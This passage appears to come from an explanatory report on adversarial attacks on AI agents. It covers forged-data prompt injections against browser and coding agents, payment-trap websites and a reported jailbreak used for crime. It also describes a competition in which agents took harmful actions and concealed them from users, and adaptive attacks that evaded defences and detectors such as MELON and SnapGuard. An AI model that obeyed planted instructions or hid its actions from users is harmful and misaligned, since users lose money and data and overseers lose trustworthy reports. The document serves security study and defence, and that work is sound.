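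An email program passes a message to an agent as labelled fields. The mail service fills in the sender's address, which the agent can usually trust, but whoever wrote the email controls the body. An attacker can write a body that imitates the labels and punctuation of the surrounding data, so part of it looks like a second email from the user's manager. Ordinary software is hard to fool this way because it follows exact rules about where a field ends, but a language model reads the punctuation much more loosely. When researchers replaced the correct quotation marks with dollar signs, one model still accepted the forgery in 38.8% of cases.

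The difference from an ordinary prompt injection fits into two lines. Let M be the model, I its instructions, T the trusted data, U the untrusted data and A the attacker's text, which the attacker can add only to U. Then

planted orders: M(I, T, U + A) ≈ M(I + A, T, U)

planted facts: M(I, T, U + A) ≈ M(I, T + A, U)

In the first case, the model acts as if A were part of its instructions, and in the second, as if A came from a source it has good reason to trust.

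The researchers demonstrated three versions of the attack on released products. In the first, a product review on a shopping page contains a fake description of a button for reading more reviews. The description uses the internal number of the real "Buy Now" button, so an agent that tries to open more reviews to summarise them buys the product instead. This worked against Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and Nanobrowser. It failed against ChatGPT Atlas, which gives page elements random identifiers that an attacker can't easily guess.

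The other two attacks worked against the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. In one, a developer tells the agent to apply only fixes recommended by a project's maintainer, and a stranger posts a comment containing text that looks like a separate comment by the maintainer. The agent then runs the stranger's command on the developer's computer. In the other, a stranger submits malicious code with a description that includes a forged record of the agent inspecting harmless code. The agent concludes that the review is already complete and accepts the submission.

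Most of these agents asked the user for permission first, but this didn't help much. Claude in Chrome asked for permission to click but didn't say which button. The coding agents based their explanations on the forged facts, so a user would probably find them convincing. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports.

Choi and colleagues also tested the attack in the laboratory. Across six models from late 2025, forged fields in ordinary structured data succeeded in 31% to 43% of cases, and forged buttons on web pages in 33% to 100%. They then ran an agent based on GPT-5.2 through simulated office, banking and travel tasks. Planted instructions succeeded in 0.2% of cases and planted facts in 49.1%. Of the defences they added, only the strictest tracking of each piece of data's origin stopped every forgery, and it reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 86.5% to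 36.5%.

The gap between 0.2% and 49.1% exaggerates how much harder false facts are to resist than planted orders. The planted orders came from an existing public collection, which developers have had time to train against, while the researchers wrote the false facts for this study. Developers may also be able to train models to notice forged fields. But the result shows that a low attack success rate for planted orders doesn't mean the rate is low for prompt injection in general.

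### Attacks by people who meant harm

Web pages are the easiest place to look for hostile attacks, since anybody can search them. In April 2026 Google published the results of scanning Common Crawl, a public archive of monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages each. Google first searched for phrases typical of prompt injection. Most of the matches were harmless, because articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases. Google then used its Gemini model to classify whether each suspicious passage fit the page's topic, and people checked the results.

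Much of what remained was not criminal. Some site owners planted jokes, such as an instruction to change the assistant's tone. Others wanted to influence how assistants summarised their pages, promote their businesses or keep AI systems away. A small number of pages contained instructions meant to steal data, and some contained commands to delete the files on a visitor's computer. Google judged these attempts crude and unlikely to succeed. It found no significant use of the more advanced methods that security researchers published in 2025.

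Google reported that the number of malicious pages rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It did not publish the counts, so the increase could be a few dozen pages or many thousands. The archive it used also leaves out most social media.

Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, written for Forcepoint in the same month, describes a similar search. One page contained instructions for AI agents to send $5,000 through PayPal, another directed them to a donation link, and a third contained a command to delete what looked like a backup directory. Sewani names no victim and doesn't show that any agent obeyed. Some of the ten pages look less sinister than his descriptions. One contains a request for a poem about corn, and another contains a request to repeat the word "cows". A page that he classifies as an attempt to steal passwords for software services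 also contains an instruction not to reveal "the flag", which is what players of hacking competitions call the secret they are looking for.

Sewani argues that identical wording on several sites points to organised tools, but copying could explain it just as well. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, examined 1.2 billion web addresses and found planted instructions on 11,700 pages, about one per 100,000 addresses. Most of the instructions followed a few recurring templates, and their aims included jokes, self-promotion and protecting content from AI companies.

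In 5,200 trials with 13 models, compliance with these instructions was at most 8%. That rate came from smaller models that received the page as plain text, and compliance was lower when models also received the page's structure. Many of the instructions were pranks that nobody had optimised, so the result shows how well amateurs do against current models. A determined attacker would probably do better.

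All three searches were best at finding text openly addressed to a machine. A comment forged to look like a project maintainer's contains no orders and would be much harder to find. The searches are therefore better evidence about crude attacks than about skilled ones.

At least some planted text has a clear criminal or commercial purpose. VPNCentral's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical* summarises a March 2026 report by Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks. Unit 42 documented 22 techniques for planting instructions. It also described what it believed was the first observed attempt to get an advertisement past an AI reviewer with planted instructions. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, August 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools aimed at agents.

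### The payment traps

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, by the security company Zscaler, provides the most detailed account of a hostile attack on agents. It describes a website that poses as documentation for a piece of programming software. The attacker filled the site with search terms so that an agent looking for help with an error would find it. In text hidden from human visitors, the attacker tells the agent that the error comes from a missing licence, which costs $3, and supplies a payment link. The page can also request a small payment in cryptocurrency, after which it displays a fake licence key. The attacker had ten code repositories linked to similar sites.

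Zscaler built an agent that could browse and make payments, gave it no spending limit, and tested it with 26 language models in a closed environment without real money. Four models paid: two older Llama models from Meta, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The website is a real attack, but these payments happened only in the laboratory. The same models might have done better in an agent that had a spending limit or asked before paying.

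A second website imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained instructions for AI systems to treat it as the official address. Two of the 26 models did so, each under different conditions, but none did when Zscaler included the real DeBank site among the pages.

It is unclear whether either site earned anything from agents. The cryptocurrency account had received payments, but they were larger than the amount requested on the page, so Zscaler suggests that they may have come from earlier scams. Human visitors can also see the offer on the payment page and could have fallen for it. *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, states that the two campaigns caused financial losses. However, the entry's summary is AI-generated, and Zscaler's report does not confirm the losses.

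Two later reports describe serious harm. Exame's *ChatGPT recomenda site falso de criptomoedas* (2026), published in September, describes a user who asked ChatGPT where to exchange a cryptocurrency token and got a link to a phishing site. He approved unlimited withdrawals there and, by his own estimate, lost about $2.1 million. Public transaction records show the withdrawal in June, but nobody has shown why ChatGPT gave that link. A scammer may have planted text to influence the model, or the model may have picked up the fraudulent address from a search, as a person might.

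In October, Business Today's *AI agents powered by Claude, Grok, Kimi allegedly target 400 banks* reported the security company Straiker's claims about a campaign in Latin America. The attackers allegedly got past the models' safety training by posing as security testers with permission, which would be a jailbreak used for crime. When the models still refused, the attackers reportedly switched to attack code they had written beforehand. Straiker found a database with thousands of records, including passwords and account details. The 400 figure refers to targets, and nobody has independently verified the findings across all of them. Anthropic reportedly revoked the access credential the attackers had used.

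### The dispute over realism

Apruzzese and colleagues argued in 2022 that real attackers rarely compute gradients. Gilmer and colleagues had made a related objection in 2018, that changes too small to notice are seldom an attacker's easiest option. Somebody who wants drivers to miss a stop sign can take it down or put a bag over it. This works on human drivers as well as on every make of car, and it requires no knowledge of machine learning.

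Later evidence largely supports them. Stickers that researchers optimised on academic models mostly failed on commercial cars. The hostile web pages contain ordinary sentences that the attackers hid with simple formatting, and the attackers promoted the pages with the usual search engine tricks. If Straiker's account is right, even attackers who relied heavily on AI models gave up on persuading the models when another method was quicker.

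This is a strong argument against using the success rate of small-change attacks to measure everyday danger, but a much weaker one against worrying about adversarial inputs in general. Spammers never needed gradients to find words that would get past a filter. Language models have made this kind of search even easier, because anyone who can write a sentence can try an attack. An attack that works 5% of the time is useful to a scammer, even one who has no idea why it works.

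The low number of confirmed victims is also hard to interpret. The victim of an attack like EchoLeak would see a broken image, and the victim of one like ShadowLeak might see nothing, so some successful attacks could have gone unnoticed. But many of the published warnings come from companies that sell protection against these attacks, and they have reason to present pranks as serious threats.

Google explains the lack of skilled attacks by cost and benefit. Prompt injection used to be difficult, and an AI system that fell for it often couldn't carry out the harmful action reliably. Suppose n agents read a planted instruction, each obeys with probability p, and each success is worth V to the attacker. The attack pays if

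n · p · V > c

where c is the cost of setting it up. Better training lowers p, but V rises when users give agents more to work with. If 1,000 agents visit a page that asks for $3 and 15% of them pay, the attacker earns $450. If only 0.2% obey but each can transfer $1,000, the attacker earns $2,000.

Many people have already given agents this kind of access. TechRadar cites a 2026 report by the company Menlo, which found that 36% of consumers had given agents access to their email, 33% to their browsers and 20% to financial accounts. When agents work unsupervised, there is also no person who might notice a strange payment. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, both for these reasons and because attackers can use their own agents to work more cheaply.

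Agents can become targets well before they are the most profitable ones, even if people remain easier to deceive, because adding a few hidden lines for agents to a scam that already targets people takes little extra work. The payment page Zscaler described was aimed at both.

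## Why is a chosen failure worse than a random one of the same frequency?

Suppose two companies use AI assistants to pay invoices, and each assistant sends one payment in a million to the wrong account. At one company this happens when the assistant misreads a digit, and at the other it happens only when a fraudster has planted a false account number. A misread number often belongs to nobody, so the bank returns the money, but the fraudster's account is real, and the fraudster soon withdraws the money.

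Security engineers distinguished chosen failures from random ones long before language models existed. Ross Anderson and Roger Needham described their work as "programming Satan's computer". Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, contrasts this with Murphy's computer, which only has to cope with random faults. An intelligent adversary, he writes, tries to make things fail "in the worst possible way at the worst possible time…again and again". Another difference is that one attack can work on every copy of the same software.

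### What an attacker can choose

Most errors do little damage. Imagine that 999 out of every 1,000 wrong payments cost €10 each and the remaining one costs €100,000. A random wrong payment then costs about €110 on average. An attacker who can cause the expensive kind at will does €100,000 of damage each time, roughly 900 times as much, with no change in the number of errors. If h(x) is the harm done when the system fails on input x, and D and S are again the test distribution and the attacker's possible inputs, then

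harm of a random failure = E[ h(x) ], for failing inputs x drawn from D

harm of a chosen failure = max h(x), for failing inputs x in S

Timing matters because many failures are harmful only if they coincide with something else. A security camera that fails to detect people for 1% of the night is a small problem if burglars come at random, because 99% of them will arrive while it works. But a burglar wearing a pattern that stops the camera from recognising him as a person causes the failure when he arrives. Suppose a system fails a fraction p of the time, and a failure would be harmful a fraction q of the time. If failures are random, harmful failures occur a fraction p · q of the time. An attacker who controls the timing can make every failure harmful, which raises the fraction to p, provided p is no larger than q. If q is 1%, that is a hundredfold increase.

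Attackers don't always control the timing. In EchoLeak, the planted instructions took effect only after an employee asked Copilot a question. The delay didn't hurt the attack, and the question made Copilot gather the documents worth stealing.

Repetition makes an attack cheaper per failure. After a random error, the next invoice is different and the assistant probably handles it correctly. An attacker can keep the input that worked and send it again. The cyclic attack on KataGo, for example, had to be found only once. If finding an input costs €10,000 and it works 20,000 times, each failure costs the attacker 50 cents, plus the cost of delivery.

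A trick that fools one bank clerk may not fool the next, because clerks have different experience and habits. But copies of a model have the same parameters and therefore the same error set, so if a company runs a thousand copies, an input that fools one will fool them all.

### A million uses a day

Suppose a system handles a million requests a day and fails on one in a million. It fails about once a day, for a different customer each day. If the failures are independent, a day with ten or more of them comes about once in 9 million days, so one employee could handle the complaints.

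If a system handles a million requests a day and somebody gets an attack that works 2% of the time into all of them, the attack causes 20,000 failures a day. The measured error rate is still one in a million, because the test distribution contains no attacks.

An attack that causes 20,000 wrong payments at once, but comes only once in 20,000 days (about 55 years), averages one wrong payment a day, the same as a system that makes one random error daily. But a company that can correct one wrong payment a day cannot correct 20,000 at once, and some of its customers may need the money that week.

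Few attackers could reach every request. With N requests a day, of which the attack reaches a share r and succeeds in a share a of those, the number of failures is

N · r · a

If an attack succeeds in 2% of the requests it reaches, it needs to reach only 50 of the day's million requests to cause one failure, which is as many as the system ordinarily has in a day. So a fairly obscure attacker could double the number of failures, and would presumably choose more harmful ones.

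### When two checks miss the same input

The usual protection against rare failures is redundancy, such as a second check on every payment. Both checks have to miss a bad payment for it to go through, and

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

If two checks each miss 1% of bad payments and the misses are independent, 0.01% of bad payments get past both. But if half of the bad payments that pass the first check also pass the second, 0.5% get past both, which is fifty times as many. Testing each check separately would not reveal the problem, because each would still miss 1%.

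Safety engineers call this common-cause failure. The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard vocabulary defines it as the failure, from a single cause, of several items that would otherwise be considered independent, and notes that the possibility of such failures makes redundancy less effective. An example is a flood that reaches both of a power plant's backup generators. According to *On the definition of common-cause failures*, a technical note in *Nuclear Safety*, common-cause failures have occurred in virtually all complex systems that rely on redundancy and contribute heavily to the risk from nuclear power plants.

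Even if two checks fail independently on ordinary inputs, some inputs get past both, and an attacker who can test against both will search for those. Independence only makes the search longer. If 0.01% of inputs get past both checks, a random search needs about 10,000 attempts to find one, compared with 200 if 0.5% do. If the checks always give the same answer to the same input, the attacker can then reuse that input, and the second check adds no protection against it. Developers who stack several attack detectors face the same problem.

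### Attacks that work on several models

A company could use a different model for the second check. How much this helps depends on how well attacks transfer between models.

In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues found that digits altered to fool one network sometimes fooled another trained on different data. They also compared two networks that differed only in the size of their hidden layers. Digits altered to fool the larger network also fooled the smaller one 20.3% of the time, and digits altered to fool the smaller network fooled the larger one 6.6% of the time.

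Each of those digits still needed its own search. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a single small change that would work on most photographs. Their program went through a set of photographs one by one. Whenever the change so far failed to alter a photograph's label, the program calculated the smallest addition that would alter it, added that to the total, and trimmed the total back to the permitted size. The researchers then added the finished pattern, which was almost invisible, to 50,000 photographs not used in the search. It changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of them, depending on the network. The pattern made for one network, VGG-19, also changed the labels of 53.6% to 73.5% of photographs on five other networks. An attacker could therefore have prepared the pattern once and had a better than even chance of changing any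 photograph's label, even on a network they had never seen.

Attackers had little control over the wrong answer, though. The pattern pushed most photographs towards a few dominant labels. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), a survey, cites a large study that found the same limit for ordinary adversarial examples. Those meant to produce one specific wrong label rarely produce it on another model. It was therefore hard to choose the most harmful failure for an image classifier and cause it on several different models.

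Jailbreaks transfer between language models too. As *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) describes, attackers can download powerful open models, use full access to them to develop a jailbreak that works for almost any forbidden request, and then try the same text on a closed model. The paper reported no known way to develop such general jailbreaks for large frontier models from queries alone, which made transfer the attacker's main route. It also reported that attacks on a model's internal representations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, fail to transfer where attacks on the input itself succeed.

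*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) compared 20 open models to find out why some jailbreaks transfer from one model to another. A jailbreak was more likely to work on a second model if it was strong against the first and the two models represented inputs in similar ways. If this holds for commercial models, the fact that a different company made the second model is weak evidence that it will catch attacks the first one missed.

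### The March 2026 competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports on a public competition that Gray Swan ran with AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. Over three weeks, 464 people competing for $40,000 in prizes made about 272,000 attempts to attack agents based on 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts (3.2%) succeeded.

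The competition had 41 scenarios. In 18 the agent used tools such as an email account or an online shop, in 15 it wrote software, and in 8 it operated a computer through a graphical interface. Each scenario opened partway through an ordinary task. The participant could write one passage that an outsider might plausibly control, such as the text of a marketing email, and had to use it to make the agent carry out a specified harmful action. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking and could try an attack as often as they liked before submitting it for judgement.

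In most scenarios, an attack also had to stay hidden. In one, a user asks an agent to check for urgent emails. The planted text has to make the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. A program checked whether the agent had taken the action. A language model then scored whether the agent's final answer concealed the attack and the action, and sometimes whether it misled the user in other ways. Of the 41 scenarios, 32 used both the program and the language model.

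The attack success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

To measure how well attacks transfer between models, Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 successful attacks and reran them on all 13 models and two others. The 44 selected attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on every other model. But none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the easier targets, worked on Opus 4.5, and only 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. A weaker model checking a stronger one may therefore do little to stop an attack that can fool the stronger one, although it could still catch ordinary mistakes.

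The researchers also looked for attacks that needed almost no changes between scenarios. The most widely successful was a group of 63 nearly identical texts, all from one participant, that presented the situation as a simulation with its own control panel. Together, these texts worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Every scenario required a specific harmful action, so language models seem less protected than image classifiers, where it is difficult to produce one chosen error on several models. A language model can carry out instructions, so the attacker can name the action.

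Some of this transfer may come from the competition's format, since participants who had beaten one model could adapt the attack for the next. An attack that beat Opus 4.5 may already have been tried on several easier models. The sample is also small, with only 44 attacks. Even on the same model, attacks did not always work a second time, although at least half of the reruns succeeded for the Claude and GPT models.

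### Failures that nobody reports

The competition required attacks to stay hidden, so its results are useful for judging incident reports. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those attempts also passed the check on the final answer. A user who read only the final answers could therefore have noticed at most about 47 of every 100 harmful actions. For Opus 4.5, which carried out far fewer, the figure is at most 76 in 100. The true numbers are probably lower, because an answer could fail the check for some other reason, and a busy user might miss a clue.

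If a share c of successful attacks leaves no sign and users report all the rest, the true number of attacks is the reported number divided by 1 − c. With c at 53%, 100 reports would mean about 213 attacks. This estimate is rough at best, because these participants were trying to hide their attacks and real attackers might not bother. But an accidental error has no reason to be well hidden, while an attacker can discard every attack that the user might notice and so get past the user as well as the system.

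Many agents record every action, so a hidden attack still leaves evidence. Dziemian and colleagues doubt that people can inspect these records effectively, because the records are long and complicated. To get a realistic count of such attacks, a company would need software to search the records for actions missing from the agents' final answers.

### Ordinary errors cluster too

Accidental failures can also have a common cause, and they can be catastrophic. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* mentions an aircraft that crashed because a single vibration affected all three parts of a system built in triplicate.

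For their own experiment, students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. In 1984 the researchers ran all of them on one million random test cases. Six versions never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If the versions had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests, but this happened on 1,255. One version failed on 323 tests, and on every one of those a version from the other university failed too. Chance would have produced less than one such coincidence. The students had made some of the same mistakes. For instance, more than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees.

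AI models show the same pattern on a larger scale. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. Their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell in perfect step. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) tested copies of the same model as forecasters and found an average correlation of about 0.68. For N forecasters with correlation ρ, the equivalent number of independent ones is

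N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

so ten copies are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. As a group, they did no better than one copy alone.

Part of this correlation may arise because some questions are harder than others. Suppose half the questions in a quiz are so easy that everyone gets them right, and two people guess on the other half by tossing separate coins. Each scores 75%. If their answers were independent across the whole quiz, they would both be right or both be wrong on 62.5% of questions, but they actually do so on 75%. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes this point about language models and concludes that the amount of "excess" agreement depends on what one counts as independent. The cause makes little difference to redundancy, because two checks that both fail on hard inputs fail together whether or not they have anything else in common.

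Ordinary errors can also be correlated, so failures that come in groups are not always caused by attackers. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces this concern to Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed in 2021 that, even without an attacker, society can be worse off when many decision-makers adopt the same scoring rule, even if the rule looks best to each of them.

Random testing can measure how often accidental failures happen, but not how often an attacker will cause them. Knight and Leveson found the shared mistakes by running random tests, so an engineer could have estimated how often two versions fail together and planned for it. Accidental shared errors also stay about as common as the difficult inputs that cause them, and nobody picks those inputs for the damage they do. An attacker can repeatedly submit an input that would otherwise never occur, chosen because the resulting failure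 is harmful, badly timed and missed by both checks. Two models that rarely fail together in a million random tests might still both fail on the same planted email.

### What holds attackers back

Attackers have to reach the system first. Khodayari and colleagues found planted instructions at about one web address in 100,000. If agents visited a million addresses at random, they would encounter about ten planted instructions. If they obeyed 2% of those, they would obey 0.2 on average, fewer than the one ordinary failure in the fleet example. But agents don't browse at random, and the fraudulent software documentation that Zscaler found was full of search terms meant to attract them.

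Participants in the competition had advantages that most real attackers lack. They saw the whole conversation, knew which action to aim for and could watch which tools the agent used. Dziemian and colleagues had also asked providers to switch off any separate filters, and they regard the measured rates as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn.

Finding a good attack takes skill or patience. The participants needed about 31 attempts per success overall and about 200 against Opus 4.5. Each of the four most widely successful groups of attacks came from a single person, which suggests that few people can write such attacks. But once an attack is published, anyone can copy it. The participants also didn't seem to be running out of successful attacks, because successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts until the end.

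Using one text on a large scale also makes it easier to find. Twenty thousand wrong payments in a day will attract attention, and investigators can search for what the affected requests have in common. An attacker who steals from five accounts a week may escape notice for much longer, but gives up most of the benefit of attacking every copy.

The same uniformity also helps the developer, because one repair works for every copy. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers, which protected every customer without anyone having to install anything. In the fleet example, with 20,000 failures a day, a repair that reached all copies after three hours would limit the total to about 2,500. Retraining a million human clerks would take far longer. However, the developer can't update copies that people have downloaded and run themselves.

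As with KataGo, a quick repair may stop only the reported attack. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained a network on photographs carrying ten of their universal patterns and then searched for a new one. The new pattern still changed the label of 76.2% of photographs, compared with 93.7% before the retraining.

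## How well do defences hold against an attacker who adapts to them?

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained their network on ten attack patterns and then stopped, so an attacker only had to find an eleventh. A developer can do better by attacking the network again after every adjustment. In 2017 Madry and colleagues expressed this as an objective that much later work on images adopted:

min over θ of E[ max L(f(x′), y) ], for (x, y) ~ D and x′ in S(x)

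The part after "min over θ" is the mixture of average and worst-case loss from the first section. The developer looks for the network parameters θ that make this mixture as small as possible.

Madry and colleagues used a search to approximate the maximum loss. For each training picture, a program changes the pixels in several small steps, each in the direction that raises the loss. After each step, it cuts any pixel change that exceeds the limit back to the limit. The network then learns the right label for the altered picture. With seven attack steps per picture, this takes about eight times as much computation as ordinary training.

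The usual test lets the attacker change each colour value in a CIFAR-10 picture by up to 8 of its 255 steps. Madry and colleagues' best network classified about 46% of the pictures correctly under attack. In 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74% against the attacks used by RobustBench, a public ranking of such networks. They estimated that larger networks and more data would raise accuracy to about 90% at most. People would apparently do no better, because some of the altered pictures no longer show the original object.

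This is real progress, but changes that most people would hardly notice still cause errors on a quarter of these tiny pictures. The protection also covers only the kind of attack used in training. A network trained to withstand small changes to every pixel may still misclassify an image that has been rotated or that contains a sticker, much as KataGo kept losing to new versions of an attack it had been trained against.

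### What a proof covers

Certified robustness replaces the search for attacks with a proof. The best-known method for large networks is randomized smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues put into its standard form in 2019. The system makes many noisy copies of a picture, runs the network on each, and returns the most common label. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ and a noisy copy gets the label "cat" with probability p, which is above one half. Then no change smaller than

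r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the system's answer. The size of a change is again the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values.

The formula is the one that links errors in noise to the distance of the nearest error, but here it gives a guarantee. When an attacker changes the picture, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it. The attacker wants as many copies as possible to leave the region that the network labels "cat". They leave fastest if the region has a flat boundary at right angles to the move. In that case, a change of size r reduces the share of "cat" copies from p to

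Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

which reaches one half when r = σΦ⁻¹(p). With any other boundary the share falls more slowly, so the guarantee holds whatever the network looks like inside. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is 1.16.

The developer has to estimate p from a limited number of noisy copies. If all n copies get the same label, p is at least 0.001^(1/n) with 99.9% confidence. At σ = 0.5, a hundred unanimous copies therefore guarantee a radius of 0.75, and a thousand guarantee 1.23. Using a hundred thousand copies instead of a hundred takes a thousand times as much computation and increases the guaranteed radius to 1.91, about two and a half times as large.

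A radius of 1.16 covers only small changes. If an attacker spreads the change evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture, each value can move by 0.021, or about five of its 255 steps. Turning a single black pixel white is a change of √3, or 1.73, which is outside the guarantee. Moving the whole picture one pixel to the side usually exceeds the radius too.

The proof also doesn't show that the answer is right. If the network labels 99% of the noisy copies of a dog "cat", that wrong answer gets the same certificate as a right one would. The noise also reduces accuracy, as it did for the network that Ford and colleagues trained on noisy pictures, and σ = 0.5 is more than three times the noise in their test. More noise doesn't always increase the radius. If doubling σ to 1 lowers p from 0.99 to 0.8, the radius falls from 1.16 to 0.84.

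For language models, the main difficulty is defining a useful limit on how much an attacker can change the text. A researcher might prove that swapping any three words of an email can't change a spam filter's answer. But someone who writes a prompt injection doesn't have to start from an existing text, so a limit on changes doesn't apply.

### Twelve defences for language models

Training on attacks is also harder with text than with images. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that one standard gradient attack on language models takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to find a 20-token suffix, compared with seven steps for an image. Developers have therefore tended to train and test their defences on existing attacks, or to run a general-purpose attack without adapting it to the defence.

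Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapt. For most of these defences, the reported attack success rate had been near zero. In each automated attack, a program repeatedly proposes attack texts, tries them on the defended model, scores the results, and uses the highest-scoring texts to write the next batch. In one version, a language model rewrites the most promising texts. In another, reinforcement learning trains the attacking model to write better ones. The researchers also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants.

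| Defence | What it does | Success rate of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | marks which text to trust | above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | above 95% |
| RPO | adds a prompt optimised against known jailbreaks | 96% to 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | trains the model on jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | trains the model on planted instructions | every case tested |
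| MetaSecAlign | trains the model on planted instructions | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | detect attacks with a separate model | above 90% each |
| PIGuard | detects attacks with a separate model | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | checks whether the text disrupts a secret test task | every case tested |
| MELON | runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

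On fixed attacks from a public benchmark, the success rate was as low as 1% against the two defences that only rearrange or mark the prompt, and MetaSecAlign's developers reported 2%. These figures were probably accurate, but they measured performance against old attacks. Designers usually have access to the public collections, and either train a defence on them or adjust it until the success rate is low. The defence may then do little more than recognise what those attacks look like. A new attacker has good reason to write something different, so a low success rate on the collection is weak evidence about what that attacker can do.

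Attackers can adapt to MELON, which runs the agent once with the user's request and once with a harmless request to summarise the same material. If the agent takes the same action both times, the action probably came from the material rather than the user, so MELON raises an alarm. An attacker who knows this can write a planted instruction that applies only when the agent is not summarising. The agent then takes a different action in the second run, so MELON raises no alarm. Even without using this knowledge, the search found texts that happened to work only in the first run.

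The rates in the table can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's original test where they could, and those tests differ. They also gave the attacker generous computing power and, for the detectors, access to the confidence score. They justify this by arguing that a defence someone can break with a day's work on ordinary hardware isn't secure in the way good encryption is. That seems like the right standard for calling a defence robust. But because the attacker had these advantages, the study shows whether each defence can be broken and much less about how much effort that takes, which matters a great deal to a company facing ordinary criminals.

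Automated attacks still miss weaknesses that people find. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, and the human participants succeeded in all of them. A case counted as a human success if anyone in the competition broke it, so a single expert would presumably have done worse. But a developer who relied on the automated search alone would have wrongly judged almost a third of those cases safe.

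### Detectors and their false alarms

A detector is a separate model that checks the main model's inputs or outputs and blocks whatever looks like an attack. It is easy to add because the main model doesn't have to change. Nasr and colleagues consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks but found that combining several did not stop adaptive attacks. Many of the successful texts looked like routine office messages, such as a note about a company policy, and a detector that blocked every such note would block a lot of ordinary mail.

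False alarms limit how strict a detector can be, especially when attacks are rare. At the rate Khodayari and colleagues found, about ten in a million web pages contain planted instructions. A detector that catches all ten but wrongly flags 1% of harmless pages will raise about 10,000 false alarms. With a thousand false alarms for every real one, users will probably stop reading the alerts.

In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (November 2026), Zhang, Zhong and colleagues measured both kinds of error for web-browsing agents. They copied pages from ten websites and added a pop-up that looked like an ordinary notice, such as a request to sign in again. Its button led to a page controlled by the attacker or downloaded a file. The attack succeeded if the agent downloaded the file, typed something into the false sign-in form or granted the attacker a permission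 before any alarm. An adaptive attacking program received a description of the defence and had up to ten tries at rewriting each pop-up.

The adaptive attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average, both against agents that saw only the screen and against agents that also received a list of the page's buttons and fields. This average is weak evidence of what adaptation adds, because the original pop-ups had already succeeded 92.0% and 89.3% of the time, respectively, against undefended agents. Most of the defences had barely reduced these rates, so adaptation had little room to raise them. The agents also ran on a small open model with 8 billion parameters, and a leading commercial model might have been harder to fool.

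SnapGuard, which inspects screenshots, was one of the few defences that worked at first. It cut the attacks' success rate to 15.9% for one kind of agent and 24.3% for the other. Once attackers adapted, the rates rose to 80.6% and 78.3%. Nearly all of SnapGuard's alarms had come from a check on how visually complex the screenshot was, and plain borders around the test pages had set off that check. The borders had nothing to do with what made the attacks dangerous, so an attacker could evade SnapGuard by changing the background.

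DeAction, which compares each proposed action with the user's task, held up somewhat better. The attack success rate against it rose from 70.4% to 74.1% for agents with access to the page's elements, and from 60.9% to 88.3% for agents without it. But it raised an alarm in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages by agents with that access.

Zhang and colleagues then retrained another detector, WARD, on their own attack pages. The attack success rate fell to zero, but the detector now flagged 39% to 77% of harmless pop-ups, up from about 1%. This is unsurprising because a false request to sign in looks much like a real one, and the dangerous part, the button's destination, doesn't appear on the screen. The researchers compare the zero rate with the rates for the original pop-ups, so they apparently didn't test the retrained detector against attacks newly adapted to it.

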